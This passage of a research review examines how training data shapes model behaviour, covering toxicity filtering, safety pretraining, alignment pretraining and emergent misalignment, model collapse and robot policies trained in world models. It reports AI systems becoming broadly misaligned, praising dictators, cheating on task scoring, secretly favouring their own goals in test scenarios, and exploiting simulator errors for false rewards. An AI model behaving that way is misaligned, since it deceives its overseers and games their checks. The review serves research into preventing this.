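entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

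Each v has length 1, so the product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as at least one of them.

Steering subtracts α times the toxicity direction from the network's activity. This also changes the reading for any other concept j by α × (v_toxicity · vⱼ). Suppose a model has seen little toxic text and represents toxicity in nearly the same direction as anger, with a cosine of 0.8. Reducing toxicity by 10 units also reduces anger by 8, so the model may become unable to write about an angry character. If the cosine were 0.3, the same correction would reduce anger by only 3 units.

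Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four internal dimensions on 12 artificial patterns to test whether more data reduces entanglement. When one group of patterns was rare, its directions were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of those patterns reduced their entanglement towards the average of about 0.8.

Li and colleagues found some evidence of a similar change in the language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the C4 model, but more of its heads were highly accurate, and steering uses only the most accurate ones. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model and about six in the C4 model.

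The steering results don't fit this explanation perfectly. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, shifting it by the same amount should do less damage to everything else. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the C4 model. The same strength setting may have produced a larger shift in the 4chan model, which would also help explain why its toxicity fell more. Better detection of toxicity could still be part of the reason, but these measurements aren't enough to tell how large a part.

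### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the information in harmful text and change how it is presented. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined this with filtering in models with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model and a smaller classifier scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores. They then treated the text in four ways:

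- They kept text with a score of 0.
- They had a language model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the sensitive material. One page offered a postcard of a lynching with almost no comment, and the rewritten version became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
- They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. They also turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education data.
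- They inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. While the model writes, a program can then discard the continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

Maini and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from writing insults. After post-training on safety examples, all the models almost always refused. The researchers then fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, and the differences reappeared:

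| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With harm markers added as well | About 8% |

Filtering alone therefore made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. This is plausible, but the comparison in the table doesn't test it. Restricting the data to a score of 0 also removes factual material, which could also affect safety. The difference is five percentage points between two models, so the comparison needs repeating.

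The evidence for adding material is stronger, because compliance fell at every step. But each step built on the previous ones, so the results don't show what each addition would do alone. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but adding it reduced compliance by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals. The success of the refusal dialogues shows that a developer can teach a model to refuse during pretraining, and that this training persists through some later training better than refusals taught only in post-training. Because the dialogues closely resemble the tests, their success is weaker evidence that the model has learned general moral principles.

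Timing mattered for the harm markers too. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the model still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

### Does deletion work better for knowledge than for behaviour?

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on dangerous biology, where deletion produced models that stayed ignorant through a good deal of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, which reports the largest of those experiments, O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but less well for tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as being rude or trying to help with a harmful request.

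An insult needs only ordinary words, a target and some idea of what people find hurtful. All of these appear in novels, news reports and advice columns, so they would stay in the training data even if every insulting forum post were deleted. By contrast, a model can't easily guess the temperature at which a particular laboratory procedure works, so it will lack that figure if no remaining document gives it.

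Consistent with this, Li and colleagues' uncorrected C4 model scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen despite training on almost no openly toxic text, and adding 4chan data raised the score by only 8.1 points. Many of the prompts were toxic, so the model could produce toxic text by continuing in their style. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. Those trained on filtered data weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than those trained on unfiltered data, and prompts containing several examples of bad answers could make the filtered models misbehave.

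O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and the existing studies can't confirm it. The biology models were four to seven times as large as the toxicity models and were tested on exam questions, while the toxicity studies measured what models wrote. The filters may also have missed different amounts of the text they were meant to remove. If a toxicity filter leaves many subtle insults in the data, a model might learn to be toxic from those, without having to assemble the behaviour from harmless text.

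A better test would use one model design, delete equal amounts of text for a fact and a behaviour, and apply the same further training to both models. It should also include cases that separate the need for specific texts from the distinction between knowledge and behaviour:

- Some behaviour depends on obscure information. Using a coded slur requires knowing an arbitrary word and its meaning. If the hypothesis is right, deleting every document that explains or uses the code should work about as well as deleting a laboratory procedure.
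- Some knowledge follows from other knowledge. A model might calculate a missing chemical quantity from general rules that remain in the data. Deleting documents that state the answer should then give little protection, particularly in a capable model.

The hypothesis would be less plausible if a model trained on text carefully checked for insults stayed polite through as much further training as the biology models withstood. This test would need artificial or hand-checked text, because no web filter finds every insult.

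### What do toxicity filters delete by mistake?

Filters can also delete harmless text about particular groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. Two of the filters are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The other two, Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT, are classifiers.

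The researchers started with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and searched them for names and words that indicate a person's gender or regional origin. They then compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
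| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that both filters and guardrails flag text mentioning marginalised groups too often. Among the filters, though, only the sexual word list shows a large difference in both comparisons. That list matters because the developers of C4 used it, and it deletes text regardless of context. It also produced the largest regional difference, flagging 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%.

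These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, not all web text about each group, and this can distort comparisons. Suppose that group X and group Y each appear in 1,000 sentences. The sexual word list flags 80 sentences about X and 200 about Y, and other filters flag another 20 about X and 200 about Y. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 80% for X and 50% for Y, even though it flagged more than twice as many sentences about Y. The audit shows which systems treat groups differently within the flagged sentences, but it can't show how much text about each group a developer would lose.

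Two linguistics students also judged whether to keep or delete each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of either choice. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep as health information. The true error rates could be considerably lower, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students agreed on 85% of their judgements.

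The filters also missed harmful text. An advertisement that sexualised women passed all four, as did 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge placed in its category for toxicity and harmful representation. Some of those sentences were probably harmless, since the students often disagreed with the guardrails.

### Dialect, status and the people who set the standard

Classifiers can flag harmless text as toxic because of the examples used to train them. Xu and colleagues give two reasons. People who label comments may be unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity.

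"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" reports experiments on GPT-2 that measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, the paper's term for its comparison dialect, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The experiments also used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African-American and White-aligned English. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American versions. With another method at a very strong setting, it was nearly 400 times as high.

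These methods act after pretraining, so the figures don't measure what a pretraining filter would do. The further training on non-toxic comments is the closest comparison, because it depends directly on which texts the labels exclude. The same errors could also make a filtered model look better in tests than it is. If the scoring tool wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a model that stops using the dialect will appear to have improved.

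Quality filters can exclude some people's writing even when they don't screen for toxicity. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, with books, Wikipedia and popular web articles as its examples of good text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher.

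Subject and style partly explain the filter's scores. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after the researchers allowed for length and style. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. The scores didn't match ratings of news sources for factual accuracy, or literary awards. The newspapers weren't a representative sample, and the data described schools and neighbourhoods rather than individual writers. Even so, a developer who used this filter to remove errors would partly be selecting text that resembles professional writing.

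### How a deletion can create a harmful pattern

When a filter removes harmless text from a group, the model has fewer examples of how members of the group write, so it may misunderstand them or continue their sentences badly. Xu and colleagues warn that people might then have to change how they write to get useful answers. The remaining text may also give a more hostile picture of the group than the original data did.

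Suppose that 1,000 documents mention a minority group, 900 of them ordinary and 100 hostile. A word-list filter deletes 360 of the ordinary documents because they discuss sexual health or use slurs that members of the group have reclaimed. It deletes only ten of the hostile ones, because most are politely worded. That leaves 540 ordinary documents and 90 hostile ones, so the hostile share rises from 10% to about 14%. There are fewer hostile documents in total, but a model that learns what usually accompanies a mention of the group now learns from a more hostile sample.

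The same problem arises when a filter deletes more true statements than false ones about a country's capital. Stranisci and colleagues trained no models, so their audit doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Before filtering, a developer could have people who know each group's language judge which documents in a random sample about that group are hostile. Comparing the share of hostile documents before and after filtering would reveal the distortion, which a count of deleted slurs would miss.

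## Does reading about bad behaviour teach a model to behave badly?

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive or attack people, from science fiction to technical papers on AI risk. Pretraining exposes a language model to these accounts, and post-training then teaches it to answer as an AI assistant. Some researchers worry that the accounts will shape how that assistant behaves.

### How a model could acquire a character

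To predict the next line of a story, a model has to represent what each character wants and how they tend to act. Anthropic describes pretraining as the stage in which models learn to simulate heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

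On this account, a model can learn that a behaviour exists without learning to display it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scenarios that each had an acceptable option and a misaligned one, meaning one that conflicts with what an AI's developers intend. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when the prompt described it as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but 99% of the time when it was asked what a misaligned AI would choose.

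But a description may affect behaviour if it is about the character the model will later play. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Repeated statements that AI systems resist being shut down could similarly lead a model to resist shutdown when it acts as an AI system.

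### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. They compared four mixtures:

- ordinary web text, including whatever it happens to say about AI
- web text without most of its discussion of AI, which meant deleting 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the data for a shorter final stage, and repeating other documents to fill the space
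- ordinary web text plus artificial documents about misaligned AI systems, which made up about 1% of the tokens
- ordinary web text plus the same amount of artificial text about AI systems that behave well

The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads to other situations.

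The researchers also tried adding artificial documents only at the very end, using about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion. All the models then had the same post-training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option. The tests after post-training used a prompt that called the models helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Before post-training: matching questions | Before: other questions | After post-training: matching questions | After: other questions |
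|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Good examples at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the 50.8% in the third row doesn't show a preference for misaligned actions. The results for bad examples at the end are stronger evidence that descriptions can do harm. Those models chose the misaligned option well over half the time, even on questions without matching documents, and post-training removed only part of the effect.

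Deleting discussion of AI helped, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of negative text. The filter removed any document with terms such as "large language models" or the name of a major AI company, including neutral and favourable ones. Post-training also reduced the benefit on matching questions from about 14 percentage points to 6.

Adding good examples worked much better than deletion. Many of the added examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and explains why it chooses another. The best-behaved models therefore trained on plenty of text about bad behaviour, but text in which the AI rejected that behaviour. Combining good examples with deletion brought only a small further improvement after post-training, from 9.3% to 7.3% on matching questions.

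Strangely, models trained on bad examples throughout ended up behaving better than models trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the experiments with 4chan posts. However, the rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in the final stage of pretraining, while the model was still training on bad examples, and they can't clearly explain why. They trained only one model on each mixture, so the result may not be reliable.

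### How general was the improvement?

The good examples closely resembled the test questions, and less similar examples had much less effect. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories were far less effective than documents about high-stakes choices. If models simply absorbed the character of the AIs they read about, the stories should have helped more. They suggest that many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply lessons from ordinary situations to dangerous ones.

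The comparison also starts from a rather weak baseline. Two other open models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, were given the same prompt and chose the misaligned option in 7.7% and 13.3% of matching questions without training on these documents. Both also did much better on tests of general ability. Good examples may therefore supply something that a model would get anyway from more extensive training.

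The effect on misaligned choices lasted through further training on about 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, with the rates staying roughly the same. It came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average performance on seven ability tests.

### The same code for a different reason

A model can also learn bad behaviour from examples that aren't about AI. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 6,000 such examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and co-authors called this emergent misalignment.

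*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's were misaligned. These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that the rate was 6%, not 20%, on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, which suggests that the better-known questions were unusually likely to produce misaligned answers.

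Betley and co-authors also ran a control with the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. A filter that looked only at the code would have treated the two datasets as identical.

Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what kind of character would give a particular answer to a particular request. In the simplest version of their theory, training works like Bayes' rule:

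new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the answer

Suppose the Assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, with starting probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, a careful Assistant would write something insecure 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 50%. When a teacher asks for insecure code, all three would write it 90% of the time.

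| Character | At the start | After one insecure answer to an ordinary request | After two | After two insecure answers to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 42% | 2% | 95% |
| Careless | 4% | 36% | 38% | 4% |
| Malicious | 1% | 22% | 60% | 1% |

All three characters would have given the same answers to the teacher, so those answers leave the probabilities unchanged. Real training changes a model much more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think this strict version of the theory is probably too strong. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, especially as post-training grows and may teach models skills or goals that no character in the pretraining data had.

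Developers already use the principle in inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. The model then learns from the same answers without becoming broadly misaligned. Training documents can have a similar effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on the scoring of their tasks. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character prevented the misalignment.

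### Where does the bad character come from?

Researchers have found signs of such a character inside the models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI models before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, as Rathi and Radford did to find medical words, and identified a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model rely more on something it had already learned.

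Experiments that alter the network support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad examples raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

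If the character comes from pretraining, stories about villains might be enough to bring it out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. Models fine-tuned on good answers in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240.
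2. They looked for internal features that had become more active, and then strengthened some of these features in the well-behaved models. One feature, which responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or "uncensored", raised the rate in the largest model to 62%. Features picked at random had almost no effect.
3. They searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features. Many of the documents they found were about villains and domination.
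4. They fine-tuned models on these documents. This did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but requests and answers that a language model had generated from the same material did.

This is the most direct evidence that describing a behaviour and demonstrating it teach a model different things. A model can learn what villains say from a villain's speech, but a villainous answer to a user teaches it what the Assistant says. However, people wrote the documents and a language model wrote the answers, so Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the format or the language model's phrasing was responsible for the difference.

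The result is compatible with Tice and colleagues' finding that descriptions can cause harm. Their documents were specifically about AI systems, totalled hundreds of millions of tokens and often described choices like those in the test. A web page about a human tyrant gives a model much less information about how an AI assistant acts.

### How well has emergent misalignment held up?

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect several times. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments that fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied widely between questions. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would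 be afterwards. The fine-tuning method also affects how widely the misalignment spreads, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same three kinds of bad advice, all of them became misaligned, including the one that had seen good examples throughout pretraining. None of the pretraining mixtures consistently led to less misalignment than the others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an invented set of tasks. The share of misaligned data in pretraining hardly affected how far misalignment spread from easy tasks, but a larger share made it spread further from a hard task.

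Misalignment may be easier to repair than to prevent. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Checking fine-tuning examples and the requests that accompany them therefore seems more useful against this problem than removing text about villains from the pretraining data.

### Training on popular social media posts

Text might also affect a model's character without describing or demonstrating any particular misconduct. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, trained four finished models on posts from Twitter/X, using two definitions of junk:

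- By engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By content, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk if they were superficial, sensational or misleading, and used the better ones as controls. It agreed with human judges on 76% of posts.

Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. After training on the posts, every model had a short round of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and worse in the rest.

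| Test | No posts | Engagement: junk | Engagement: control | Content: junk | Content: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 57.2 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 76.6 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 71.0 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 93.8 |
| Risk from harmful requests | 61.4 | 88.8 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 25.8 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 24.2 |
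| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 33.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |

Xing and colleagues found that short, popular posts did more damage than posts with poor content. When they tested popularity and length separately, popularity lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points and shortness by 10, but shortness raised the risk from harmful requests much more. An ordinary quality filter could therefore miss some of the most damaging posts.

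In most of its wrong answers to science questions, the damaged model gave no reasoning, perhaps because it had learned to write as briefly as people do on Twitter. But asking it to criticise and revise its own answers made them worse, so the damage went beyond style. Corrections from GPT-4o-mini helped, although GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model and may have supplied knowledge as well as better habits.

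The proportion of junk posts was also extreme. When only 20% of the posts were junk by the engagement definition, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning, compared with 72.1 for the control posts alone, and its long-text score was the same in both cases. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a few popular posts in a large, varied dataset would do much harm.

### What do the personality scores measure?

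The personality results are harder to interpret. The test, TRAIT, describes a situation and offers four responses, two of which indicate the trait being measured, so a model that answered at random would score about 50. Training on the long, unpopular control posts raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, which could mean that its character got worse or that its answers became more random. Training on junk posts raised the score to 75.7, which is too high for random answers alone to explain.

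Tice and colleagues saw a similar problem with the same test. Before post-training, their model trained on text without AI discussion scored higher on undesirable traits than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

The scores don't rise steadily with the amount of junk, either. Under the content definition of junk, the psychopathy score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with only junk. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it asks for decisions in concrete situations instead of self-descriptions, and they cite evidence that it is robust to changes in wording. Neither point explains such large swings. Their averages across models are also imprecise because they cover only four models.

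### Repairing the damage

Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama by instruction tuning it on up to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired versions were still 17.3 points worse than the original on science questions, 9 points worse on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Training it on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web text helped less.

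This contrasts with emergent misalignment, which a few hundred examples reversed, possibly because switching to a different character requires less training than relearning a skill. But the repair tests used little data, and their instruction examples came from a single general-purpose set. For comparison, Tice and colleagues used more than two million conversations for post-training. Xing and colleagues' results show that a modest amount of clean data was not enough to repair the damage, but they don't establish that the damage was permanent.

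### Do such tests predict conduct in use?

All three lines of research rely mainly on short questions. Tice and colleagues give some evidence that their questions measure more than a preference for certain wording, because models with emergent misalignment also chose the misaligned option much more often. But they acknowledge that their test measures tendencies, not whether a model would carry out a harmful plan. Finding that out would require long tasks that involve using tools, which models of this size can't manage.

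Short tests can miss serious problems. In Anthropic's work on cheating, standard post-training made the models behave well in conversation, but they remained misaligned when working on tasks as agents. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that models fine-tuned on a misaligned model's descriptions of itself took more misaligned actions but made relatively few misaligned statements. Refusal tests can also mislead, because a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes.

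A developer comparing two training datasets would therefore learn more by giving the resulting models the same post-training, then testing them on long tasks with real opportunities to cheat or deceive. If a dataset improves only a model's answers to questions about such situations, it may have taught the model what a good AI would say without changing how it acts.

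## Do flaws grow when models learn from model-generated data?

Language models wrote some of the training data in the experiments described so far, such as the documents about well-behaved AI systems and the rewritten versions of harmful web pages. Robot developers also use world models to generate practice videos. Generated data is cheap and easy to adapt, but it can pass on flaws from the model that produced it. If developers repeat the process, a small flaw in one model can become a large one in a later model.

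### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a robot's log has 100 records, one of which shows its wheels slipping. A model learns these proportions exactly and generates 100 new records, which replace the log. Each new record has a 1% chance of showing a slip, so there is a 37% chance that none does. The next model would then give slipping a probability of zero, and no later model could generate a slip. If the process repeats, the chance that slips have disappeared rises to about 53% by the second generation and 84% by the tenth.

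The loss in this example comes only from drawing a limited sample each time, since no model makes a mistake. Over many such chains, the average share of slips stays at 1%, because slips become much more common in a few. With 1,000 records and ten slips, the chance of losing all the slips in the first generation is about 0.004%.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the way models degrade when they are trained on earlier models' output. Early in a collapse, models lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Compounding error in a rollout is a different problem, because the errors build up while the model stays the same.

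Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a continuation of every 64-token passage in the dataset, and these continuations formed a dataset of the same size for fine-tuning the next copy. Later generations did worse, although they still learned part of the task. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Repeated training therefore introduced errors as well as removing rare material.

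When each new generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. These models made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling in proportion to their probability. Beam search would omit rare text even if the model were perfect, so collapse might be slower with ordinary sampling.

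### Keeping the original data

In the wheel-slip example, the developer could add the generated records to the original log instead of replacing it. If the first 100 generated records contained no slips, the combined log would still have one slip in 200 records, and the next model would give slipping a probability of 0.5% instead of zero.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, then used each model to generate a new dataset, as large as the first, for training the next. Models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when new data replaced the old, but later models did as well as the first or better when new data was added to the old. In a control, the training data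 grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

They also proved a similar result for a chain of simple linear models. If fitting the first model produces one unit of squared error, the total grows roughly as follows:

| Data for each new generation | Total error | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
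|---|---|---|---|
| A new dataset of fixed size | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | 100 |
| A new, larger dataset each time | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| All earlier data plus a new batch | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the last case, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data at generation i, so its random error has a weight of 1/i, or 1/i² when squared. The sum of these squared weights never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are.

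But rare cases can still be lost even when the total error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. When they replaced the data each time, the models eventually produced only one kind of face. Keeping all the data made quality decline much more slowly, but details such as glasses still disappeared.

Research since then has focused on how much real data a developer needs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists two main remedies: keeping all earlier data and adding new real data in each round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that keeping all earlier data can still produce a worse final model than training on real data alone, because generated data eventually makes up too much of the total. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, which reviews research on self-improving AI,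 is more pessimistic and describes collapse as highly sensitive to even very small amounts of generated data.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can avoid runaway error and still be worse than one trained only on real data. In practice, the risk depends on what the generated data replaces. Adding it to a complete archive is fairly safe in these experiments, but deleting untidy human text to make room for polished generated text would remove the archive's protection.

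### How a policy learns to exploit a world model's errors

A policy that practises inside a world model can turn a rare prediction error into a habit, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in its simulated shooting game. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, use a training loop in which the same thing could happen to a robot:

1. The policy receives an image and a written instruction, then chooses a short series of actions.
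2. The world model generates the video frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from those frames.
3. After up to 40 steps, a vision-language model watches the video and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. The program runs eight attempts from the same starting image and scores each one as (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
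5. Training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

Suppose a robot makes eight simulated attempts to pick up a carrot, and the first seven fail. In the eighth, the gripper closes beside the carrot, but the world model shows the carrot rising. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average (0.125), divided by the standard deviation (about 0.35), so the false success scores about +2.5 and each failure about −0.35. Training therefore favours the miss, and more attempts are likely to repeat it in the next round. The simulated success rate will rise while the real robot picks up nothing. False successes do the most damage on difficult tasks, because a success scores higher when the other attempts fail.

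A trial on a real robot reveals the error because the carrot stays on the table. The developer can correct the error by adding the recording of the trial to the world model's training data, then resume practice. The real-robot trials have to continue, since the updated policy may encounter a different error.

Sharma and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per task for most results. They started with a policy trained on human demonstrations and compared three ways of improving it: practice in the world model, practice in a hand-built simulator, and further imitation of a mixture of demonstrations and world-model videos that a vision-language model had judged successful.

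| Task | Demonstrations only | Further imitation | Practice in the simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The world model was accurate enough to help with three of the four tasks. It is harder to compare with the simulator, because the simulator gave partial rewards for progress instead of a single reward for success. Sharma and colleagues suggest that further imitation did worse partly because it is more vulnerable to hallucinations and incorrect judgements of success.

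They warn that policies could exploit hallucinated physics, but they don't measure how often this happens. Practice with distracting objects or new instructions raised success from 74% to between 78% and 81%. However, they measured success inside the world model, where a policy that had learned to exploit errors would also score well.

They also updated the world model with about 100 real recordings per task. After practice in the updated model, the policy closed the real drawer 95% of the time. But another policy had reached 100% on this task without any new recordings, by practising from a single image of the test scene, although it generally got worse at other tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the real recordings helped.

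### Checking generated recordings before training

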